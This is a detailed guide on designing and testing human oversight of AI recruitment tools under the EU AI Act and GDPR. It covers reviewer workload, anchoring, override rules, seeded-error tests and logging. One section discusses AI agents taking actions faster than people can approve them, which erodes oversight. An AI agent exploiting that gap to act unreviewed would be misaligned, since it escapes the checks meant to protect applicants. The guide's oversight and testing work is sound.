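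Selective review reduces reviewers' workload, but the selection rule determines whose applications a person reads. An employer that sends reviewers only the tool's low-confidence decisions may miss bias, because a tool that has learned to mark down career breaks may do so with high confidence. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, because they often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of high-confidence decisions, including rejections, which recruiters do not see if they review only the tool's shortlist.

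### How many reviewers the work takes

Suppose the employer receives 10,000 applications a week. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to read files for 38 hours a week and do nothing else.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every application, 31 seconds each | 86 | 2.3 |
| Every application, 1 minute 40 seconds each | 278 | 7.3 |
| Every application, 5 minutes each | 833 | 22 |
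| Every application, 5 minutes each, two reviewers | 1,667 | 44 |
| 2,000 borderline applications and 5% of the rest, 5 minutes each | 200 | 5.3 |

The 31-second figure is a reported median for recruiters. A later revision of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) cites it and suggests that time pressure may worsen reviewers' biases. The figure comes from an experiment that Bergman ran with the founder of interviewing.io, which offers engineers practice interviews. For *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' CVs each. The recruiters said whether they would interview each engineer and how likely that engineer was to pass a technical interview. They made nearly 2,200 evaluations, earned a bonus for accurate predictions and saw no AI advice.

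The figure describes how fast some American-style tech recruiting goes, and it is a poor target for anyone else. The recruiters' interview choices matched the engineers' results in practice interviews only 55% of the time. The workload at that pace is also probably more than 86 hours. Recruiters spent a median of 44 seconds on candidates they rejected and 25 on those they advanced, so a pile of mostly rejections would take longer. Total hours also depend on the mean, which a few slow files can pull well above the median.

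Slowing down, as Lerner and Bergman advise, is less certain to help than they imply. They associate evaluations of more than 45 seconds with better accuracy and put the gain from 15 extra seconds at 34%. But recruiters chose how long to spend on each file, so the difference may partly reflect which files they spent longer on. In an earlier experiment, Lerner found a median time of 1 minute 40 seconds and concluded that time did not matter.

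Five minutes is likewise only an assumption. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that no single time suits every decision, and suggests going through cases with reviewers to see how long they need. An employer can do this with invented applications before it buys the tool. If reviewers need five minutes per file in the trial and can concentrate for six hours a day, each can handle 72 files a day, and the employer needs about 28 people rather than 22.

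An employer can then easily set a daily maximum. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes decisions. If an employer cannot pay for the hours, it can use the hiring tool for fewer vacancies or limit what the tool decides. Cutting the time per file to fit the budget is the option most likely to lead reviewers to approve by habit.

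### When human involvement counts in law

Selective review appears to take little reviewer time in the table because no person reads 7,600 of the 10,000 applications. That makes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relevant, and it already applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives as examples recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit applications.

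As the law firm TLT summarises it, Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows them. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more promising. The European data protection authorities' joint guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated means to sift out irrelevant ones. An employer that relies on this exception must still let rejected applicants obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. (The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check the current text.)

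Employers cannot safely assume that putting a recruiter at the end of the process takes them outside Article 22. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency that gave a bank a score for a loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the bank made the final choice. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

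It mattered to the ruling that, by the referring court's description, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In a March 2025 letter in the records of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), the Dutch government accepted that a decision can therefore count as automated even if a person takes the last step. The law firm note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (Bristows) explains that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article binds an organisation even before anyone complains. By the ruling's logic, a software company that scores applicants for many employers may be making automated decisions itself.

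A careful recruiter may agree with a good tool 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that review is a formality. But an employer is in a position close to the bank's if its recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score and it cannot show what they examined. The EDPS's 2025 paper advises presuming automation wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The paper does not interpret the law, but the presumption is prudent after SCHUFA.

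The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone furthest in describing what real involvement requires. Its draft guidance says reviewers should consider all relevant information, including facts the algorithm never received, and be free in practice to overrule the algorithm. If they can't weigh anything beyond the algorithm's output, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. It keeps the same four themes of people, technology, process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

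Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may automatically select cases for human review based on risk, without a specific law, if they have first investigated and dealt with the danger of discrimination and a meaningful human assessment follows. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) applied this to the Dutch tax administration in August, specifying that serious consequences may follow only after that assessment and that the selection itself must not automatically have other serious effects. A hiring tool can fit this pattern if it flags files for a closer look, but not if it removes applicants from the recruiter's queue.

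### What the reviewer sees, and when

A recruiter who sees "reject" before opening a file tends to judge the file against that label, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a 2021 study by Green and Chen, who found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. Reviewers can counter this by recording their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, partly because it gives auditors a record.

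Sorting the queue by score, or putting likely rejections in a separate folder, also reveals the tool's recommendation before the recruiter reads a file. A single queue in random order avoids both problems. The Dutch authority also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot infer anything from a file's presence in the queue.

Judging first uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the recruiter has to read every file in full. It also gives the recruiter's own preferences more influence, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better than chance without AI. Reviewers may also dislike the procedure, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do not curb their over-reliance. A workable compromise is to require a first judgement for a random tenth of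 the files, which reviewers should not be able to identify in advance. With 10,000 applications a week and five minutes per file, this would take about 83 hours a week.

#### Hiding personal attributes

The Danish recruiters' results are a reason to hide names and photos from reviewers, though not proof that hiding them makes decisions fairer. In its checklist, the EDPS also recommends masking sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need, mainly for data protection.

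Hiding attributes can remove favourable treatment as well as prejudice. Lerner and Bergman found that recruiters were 21% more likely to want to interview Black or Hispanic engineers, after accounting for features such as experience at a famous company. They attribute this to employers' diversity policies, whose effect would disappear if recruiters could not see clues to race or ethnicity. Masking also takes work, because software that deletes a name may leave other clues to gender, such as membership of a women's football club. And it can remove facts an applicant needs the recruiter to know, such as the reason for a career break or a request for a disability adjustment.

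Hiding attributes from the tool is a separate decision from hiding them from reviewers. Li and colleagues simulated screening algorithms on applications to a large American company, whose recruiters had given 9.4% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that picked the applicants most likely to be hired cut this share to 4.2%, while one that also gave chances to applicants it knew less about raised it to 24.3%. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender, the Black, Hispanic and female shares still rose above the recruiters' level. In this simulation, how the algorithm handled uncertainty mattered more than whether it could see the attributes. To audit reviewers' decisions later, the employer also has to keep the group data somewhere reviewers cannot see it.

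#### Explaining the recommendation

Article 14(4)(c) requires that reviewers be able to interpret the output, which they can hardly do with a bare score of 0.5. But explanations can make errors harder to catch. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a machine's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

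An explanation is safer if the reviewer can check it against the file. If the explanation is "The vacancy requires a forklift licence and the tool found none", the recruiter can check the CV, where the licence may appear under another name. "Limited fit with the role" gives the recruiter nothing specific to check. The Dutch authority warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt and recommends neutral colours. The EDPS checklist adds confidence scores, which help only if high-confidence results contain few errors for every group. Someone has to test that before reviewers see the scores.

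Recruitment tools built on large language models (LLMs) make checking harder. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents questions, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, that providers of such tools should answer to meet the AI Act. In the type of system it covers, software extracts facts from a CV, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores the applicant and compiles a shortlist. A person is involved only in the final decision. If the model misreads a CV at the start, the mistake affects every later step, and a recruiter who sees only the extracted summary cannot notice it. Reviewers therefore need to see the original CV alongside the summary.

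Punzi and colleagues also point out that many providers build on another company's model and may not get the technical information they need from it. The employer then struggles to oversee a tool that its supplier cannot fully explain. A buyer should ask which company's model does the scoring and whether that company can change it without notice.

### Written grounds for an override

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a jobseeker's category, but according to the EDPS they lacked clear guidelines on when and how to do so. The JRC's interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

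For a hiring tool, written grounds for overriding it might include a misread document, an equivalent foreign qualification or relevant experience the tool did not count. The list should also state which reasons are not acceptable, such as a vague sense that someone would not fit in. Almost any override is defensible unless the grounds are written down, and written grounds also let an auditor check whether reviewers apply the same ones to every group.

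A closed list of reasons would be too rigid. It would conflict with Article 14(4)(d), under which a reviewer must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, and would make the review look less like human judgement under Article 22. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises that reviewers should be able to add factors they consider relevant, so the list needs an "other" category with a space for the reason. The form should also ask for a reason when the recruiter agrees with the tool, because if only disagreement requires typing, agreeing becomes the quickest way to get through the queue.

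### A second reviewer

Article 14(5) requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. Under recital 73, these people may come from different organisations and may include the system's operator, and an automatic log entry can be enough to record each verification.

AESIA's account of which systems this covers is narrower than the Act's definition, so deployers should be careful with it. AESIA describes identification as a search through an entire population, and distinguishes it from recognition within a limited, preselected group. The Act's definition covers comparison with any reference database, whatever its size, so a match against a watchlist of 200 people is still identification.

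Most of the protection from a second reviewer depends on the two people checking the match "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will confirm it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%, and if the second reviewer copies the first, it is 20%. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but it does not make the errors fully independent, because both people see the same blurred image and confidence score and may share the same prejudice.

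For other uses, the EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, with a documented way to break ties. Ties would be common in hiring. In Lerner and Bergman's experiment, two recruiters reviewing the same CV agreed only 64% of the time. Recruiters recommended 62% of candidates, so two people recommending candidates at random at that rate would have agreed about 53% of the time. With similar disagreement, 3,600 of the 10,000 weekly applications would need a third review, adding 300 hours to the 1,667 in the table.

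The employer must also decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects someone and each of two reviewers independently has a 50% chance of noticing. If one objection is enough to advance the applicant, they correct the error 75% of the time. If both must object, they correct it only 25% of the time, less often than a single reviewer would. A cheaper design sends a second reviewer only the rejections near the cut-off and a random sample of other files.

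### Protection from pressure to agree

Formal authority to override an algorithm has little effect if using it is risky. In the Polish employment service, advisers rarely changed the algorithm's categories, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change. An adviser cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain themselves.

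Targets can have the same effect without a threat. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy and that many employees processed notices without proper review.

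Some protections require few resources. The EDPS checklist includes writing the power to override into the job description and letting staff halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a systemic problem. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keep oversight away from anyone who benefits from approval, which in recruitment rules out a reviewer whose bonus depends on how fast vacancies are filled. Together, these last two measures slow hiring and require extra staff.

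Reviewers who are free to override the tool can use that freedom to discriminate, so the employer still has to monitor overrides. The Dutch authority recognises that monitoring can deter reviewers from challenging the algorithm, but it still wants quality checks and argues against punishing honest mistakes. Investigating every override would recreate the Polish problem, so managers should instead look for patterns across many decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the tool. They should also tell reviewers in advance how they will use the results.

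### Agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent carries out a series of steps with little human direction. In recruitment, it might search CV databases, write to candidates, rank the replies, schedule interviews and send rejections. If it takes ten steps per application, 10,000 applications a week produce 100,000 actions. Even at 31 seconds each, a person would need 861 hours to approve them all.

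Mitchell and colleagues argue that people stop paying attention to a system's requests for approval when they are constant, and that long use of such systems erodes the skills people need for oversight. Their position paper draws largely on research into coding assistants and older forms of automation, so it does not establish how quickly recruiters would lose those skills, but the mismatch in speed between such systems and their reviewers needs no further proof.

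Their remedies reserve human attention for consequential actions. The deployer specifies what the agent may do alone, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent has to stop for human verification before any consequential action. A hiring agent could schedule interviews freely but would have to wait for a recruiter before rejecting anyone. The agent's searches also need checking, because reviewing rejections won't reveal candidates the agent never found. Periodic manual searches would show who is missing.

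Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people review related actions in batches. This works for changes to a computer program, where the pieces form a whole, and for the agent's routine steps. But each rejection needs its own decision. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections with one click has not considered each applicant, and the employer would struggle to show meaningful involvement under Article 22.

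### Describing the arrangement in an impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. For most Annex III uses, the duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank with a credit model must therefore do the assessment, as must a city council with a hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

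The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the provider's instructions for use. It must also cover the process in which the system operates, how long and how often the deployer will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise. The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and updates the assessment when any of these elements changes.

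Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures, but not evidence that they work. An entry such as "A recruiter reviews all recommendations" gives a supervisor nothing to check, though it might satisfy a lenient reader. A useful entry states where in the process review happens, the expected volume, the minutes per file, the number of reviewers, what reviewers see first, who can override and how ties are resolved. Readers can then calculate, for example, that three reviewers handling 10,000 applications a week have about 41 seconds for each file.

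Private employers not covered by Article 27 will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and deployers covered by Article 27 can build on that assessment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects the assessment to record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. It also advises testing the process with reviewers before launch and recording the results in the assessment, including how much time the reviewers needed and what they did not know. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight arrangements whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

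## Choosing, training and testing reviewers

Article 26(2) requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support but doesn't define these terms, so the employer has to choose its own evidence for each. The checks below are one way to do this, though the Act prescribes none of them.

| Requirement | What to establish | Evidence an auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence in the subject | The recruiter can judge applicants for this kind of job without the tool | Decisions on sample files, compared with answers that experienced hiring managers agreed on beforehand |
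| Competence in discrimination law | The recruiter recognises unlawful grounds, including neutral-looking rules that disadvantage one group | Written answers on hard cases, such as a rule against career breaks |
| Training on the tool's known errors | The recruiter knows for which groups the tool errs more often, and in which direction | A short test based on the provider's accuracy figures for each group |
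| Authority | Overrides stand, and nobody loses pay or standing for making them | Overrides that managers reversed; appraisal and bonus rules |
| Support | The recruiter has enough time and someone to ask | Time per file; questions raised and the answers given |

Employers can teach reviewers how the tool's errors vary by group only if the provider discloses this information. The provider's technical documentation must state accuracy for specific groups, but it is written for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. Employers receive the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must cover performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Employers should therefore ask for these figures in the contract.

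There is some evidence for choosing reviewers who know the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey attributes much of the difference to motivation, so expertise may matter partly because experts care about the result. A job title alone is weak evidence that someone will review well, since the professionals in the JRC's experiment chose poorly without AI, although their task was artificial.

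Organisations typically give oversight either to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Few people are both. For example, a recruiter who can judge a welder's CV may not notice that rejections of women have risen by a third, while an analyst who notices may know nothing about welding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that subject experts review borderline cases while developers analyse the system's behaviour over time.

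### What Article 4 now requires

Since July 2026, the Act has required less under Article 4, the AI literacy provision that seems the obvious legal basis for training reviewers. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. It explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

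According to Recital 8, the change was made because stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies. Under the amended article, the Commission is also to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, is to adopt recommendations with common objectives.

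Article 4 applies to AI systems in general. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) goes further and requires that the people assigned to oversight actually have the necessary competence and training. The amendment did not change that provision. An employer that gives all its recruiters a general online course on AI may well satisfy Article 4. But from December 2027, if one of those recruiters reviews applications without understanding how the tool works, the "no guarantee" sentence in Article 4 is unlikely to excuse the employer under Article 26(2).

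Article 4 still requires organisations to consider the people or groups they will use the system on. That wording supports teaching recruiters how errors differ between groups, which a general course on AI would probably leave out.

### Who has to prevent automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) compare this division of duties with the causes psychologists have proposed, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for results, the social environment and how the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while most of the other causes depend on how the deployer organises the work.

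Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They also see a risk of overcorrection. Because over-reliance is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, providers have an incentive to make reviewers doubt the system's output even when it is sound. The resulting mistakes harm the employer and may violate some applicants' rights.

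They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so notification is not enough, and a provider that never checks whether its measures made anyone more aware has not met the requirement. They also read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, which would oblige deployers that control the causes of the bias to raise awareness, but they present this reading only as plausible. A provider could reply that the text requires only awareness.

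Being aware of automation bias is different from making better decisions. A recruiter who can define the term in a quiz may still go along with a "reject" label at the end of a long shift. A shorter queue may reduce the bias without teaching the recruiter anything about it.

An authority would also find automation bias hard to prove. One wrong decision does not establish it, and showing a pattern requires knowing what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that promises to keep every group's selection rate at or above 80% of the highest group's. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A recruiter who sees that figure and leaves the list alone has not necessarily deferred to the tool, because one more woman would have made the rates equal and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a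 fixed ratio. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect such cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and how quickly they decided.

### What changes reviewers' behaviour

In the JRC's experiment, participants who received a warning followed the biased AI no less than others followed the fair one. This result is discouraging, but the warning may have had an effect that the experiment could not detect, because nobody used the biased AI without a warning.

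The most relevant result on bias-awareness training comes from Wilson and colleagues, who found weak evidence that taking an implicit association test first reduces stereotyped choices. Taking a test is not the same as taking a training course, though. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that psychologists still dispute how well such tests predict discrimination, so an employer should not choose or exclude reviewers by their scores. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers more generally and from showing them confidence scores.

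Repeated use alone does not seem to teach people when to distrust a tool. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. Ordinary recruitment offers even less chance to learn, because recruiters seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Practice on cases with known answers can supply that feedback, which is a good reason to try it, but this does not prove that recruiters then make better decisions on real applications.

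The case for requiring written reasons is also indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so people who expect to justify a decision may check it more carefully. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The finding about effort is a further reason to require written reasons when reviewers agree with the tool as well as when they override it, since requiring them only for overrides would make overriding more work.

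Better evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on people before turning to language models, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The paper also helps account for the mixed results of AI explanations, which reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it.

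None of these results establishes a lasting change. The JRC and Wilson and colleagues each observed people in a single session, which is weak evidence of how they would behave after several months in a job, even if the session had several rounds. Changes to the procedure don't depend on recruiters remembering their training, because a screen can prompt them for their own judgement first on every file. Even then, recruiters may learn to enter a quick guess. An employer should therefore measure performance before training, soon afterwards and again some months later.

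### Testing oversight instead of presuming it

Employers can check oversight against a list or measure what reviewers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* One of their sample checklist items is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An employer could satisfy that item just by sending an email. An empirical test would measure how many faulty outputs reviewers detect and correct while monitoring the system for a set period.

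Testing takes time and requires people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum therefore suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

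Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect little support for making it compulsory. The Parliament Magazine piece proposed mandatory randomised trials and said that a system should not be deployed in its current form if human oversight could not prevent its biases. The Act contains no such requirement.

The argument for testing anyway is that a list of training dates is no evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The time required is moderate for a large employer, since one reviewer needs about 17 hours for 200 files at five minutes each. A small employer could use fewer files and treat the result as rough, or ask the provider to pool results from several customers.

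### AESIA's "forced error" test

The most concrete official advice on testing comes from AESIA, which recommends what it calls a "forced error" mode as a measure against automation bias. It is a seeded error test, in which reviewers have to find known wrong outputs among sound ones. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The provider builds a mode into the system that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and describes it in the manuals.
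2. The deployer switches the mode on in a test environment, with data and cases equal to those of live use.
3. Reviewers work through the cases. When they find a wrong output, they mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.
4. The deployer analyses their responses to assess how well they can oversee the system.

AESIA wants deployers to do this both before the system goes live and as a training exercise. In one of its examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error and give the correct dose. In another, the system proposes an amount of family aid that does not match the family's income and needs. For a hiring tool, the equivalent might be a recommendation to reject someone who meets every requirement in the job advertisement.

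The provider should make the mode available only in test environments. In live use, if a recruiter missed a planted rejection, a real applicant would lose an interview, and the false output could end up in the data later used to retrain the tool. An employer could avoid the direct harm by mixing invented applicants into the live queue, but this goes beyond AESIA's advice, and someone would have to keep the invented files out of shortlists, statistics and training data.

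Keeping the test separate makes it less realistic. Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably look harder, particularly if one output in five is wrong, so their scores are best read as an upper limit on what they catch in daily work.

AESIA's description focuses on whether reviewers notice errors. To find bias, an employer also has to record how reviewers treat sound outputs and test them with comparable errors about different groups. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards people for being suspicious. Its remedy is to include items that are surprising but true. In hiring, one such item might be a sound rejection of an impressive applicant who lacks a legally required licence.

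The employer also needs an answer key, ideally with answers that two experienced people reached independently. If they can't agree on a file, it has no right answer and should not count toward the score. The file is still useful for a separate comparison of how often reviewers override the tool for equally borderline men and women.

### Separating discernment from readiness to object

Suppose a test contains 200 recommendations to reject an applicant, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are sound. Two reviewers work through them and object to those they consider wrong.

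| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong outputs | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Objections to sound outputs | 16 of 160 (10%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 174 of 200 (87%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.30 | −0.34 |

Two reviewers who catch the same number of errors can still differ in how they judge the evidence. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, shows how. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is the tendency to report an error given the same perceived evidence.

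The calculation needs only two proportions. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer objects to. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For reviewer A, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.96. For reviewer B, z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.67. A reviewer who guessed would have a d′ of 0. A negative c means that a reviewer objects readily, and a positive c means that they need stronger evidence before objecting. These formulas make the simplifying assumption that the evidence for wrong and for sound outputs follows normal curves of equal width.

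Reviewer B has trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones and objects to more than half of them all. Accepting every recommendation would give 160 correct decisions, 50 more than B achieves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a related result from a mathematical model, in which a tendency to accept the AI's advice can help a person who is less accurate than the AI, even if that person is poor at spotting its errors. In hiring, though, accepting every recommendation would leave all 40 wrongful rejections in place, so the number of correct decisions cannot be the only measure.

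The two scores call for different training. B needs to learn to recognise wrong recommendations, and a course that urged B to challenge the tool more often would only add mistaken objections. A is already discerning, and the employer might want A to object more readily. A reviewer with A's discernment and B's readiness to object would catch about 36 of the 40 errors but make about 42 mistaken objections. Compared with A's actual results, six more applicants would get an interview they deserved, and 26 more would get one they did not deserve. Whether that is better depends on how serious the employer considers each kind of mistake and on how common errors are. If only 2% of live recommendations are wrong, rather than the 20% in the test, reviewers should want stronger evidence before they object.

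In a small test, a reviewer may catch every error, which makes H equal to 1 and d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard remedy of adding 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of cases. This lowers reviewer A's d′ only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.92.

### Comparing errors caught for men and women

Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrongful rejections concern men and 20 concern women. Reviewer A catches 18 of the men's (90%) and 12 of the women's (60%). The overall figure of 75% does not show this difference. If A worked the same way on real applications, the review would create a gap in favour of men even if the tool wrongly rejected men and women equally often.

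Twenty cases per group are too few to establish this. If A were equally good at catching errors for both groups and missed ten in total, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to more than 50 percentage points. Testing several people makes false alarms more likely. If ten even-handed reviewers each had A's overall score, the chance that at least one would show such a gap would be nearly 50%.

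The women's files may also have been harder, because a missed licence is easier to spot than an unfair penalty for a career break. The employer can rule this out by preparing two versions of each file that differ only in the applicant's gender, and giving each version to half of the reviewers. If the live screen hides names, the test should hide them too and vary only the clues to gender that recruiters would normally see.

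Even a real gap could have two causes, and A's objections to sound rejections help to distinguish them. Suppose 80 of the sound rejections concern men and 80 concern women. If A objected to eight in each group, A's d′ would be about 2.6 for men and 1.5 for women. A would then be worse at recognising errors in women's files, and practice on such files might help. But if A objected to 14 of the men's sound rejections and only two of the women's, d′ would be about 2.2 for both groups. A would then recognise errors equally well in both groups but object more readily when the rejected candidate was a man. More practice in spotting errors would not correct this selective override.

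Every recommendation in this test is a rejection, so the test can detect only overrides in the candidate's favour. To find out whether A turns down women whom the tool rightly recommends, the employer needs a second set of files in which the tool recommends an interview.

A test needs about 130 wrongful rejections per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points around A's average, and about 290 for a gap of 10 points. That is too many for one person, but 15 reviewers with 20 per group would provide 300 per group. These would give slightly less information than 300 independent answers, because one reviewer's answers tend to resemble each other. The pooled result would describe the team and could not show whether A treats women worse. The employer should therefore test A again on new files before drawing any conclusion about A's fairness.

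## What to record about each reviewed decision

A seeded error test measures what reviewers can do when they know someone is testing them. An auditor needs a record of each decision to find out what they do with real applications. The AI Act has few rules on what that record must contain.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep these logs for at least six months. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so an employer whose hiring tool runs on the provider's servers should settle by contract who keeps which logs. Regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial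 services law already requires.

Article 12(3) is the only paragraph that lists minimum contents for logs, and it applies only to remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and, under point (d), the identity of the people who verified the result. Hiring and credit tools have no equivalent list, so a hiring tool's log might comply even if it contains only scores, timestamps and error codes, with no record of the recruiter.

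### Whether the law requires a record of the reviewer's decision

The narrower reading relies on that contrast. If the legislature mentioned the verifying persons for only one class of system, it presumably meant to leave them out for the rest. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads the Act this way and finds no minimum log content for any other Annex III use. The Commission's request to the standards bodies doesn't add any, because it is limited to specifications covering "all elements referred to in Article 12". The contents list of CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, also fits the narrower reading. It includes a clause on "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification, although another clause covers events that help deployers monitor a system.

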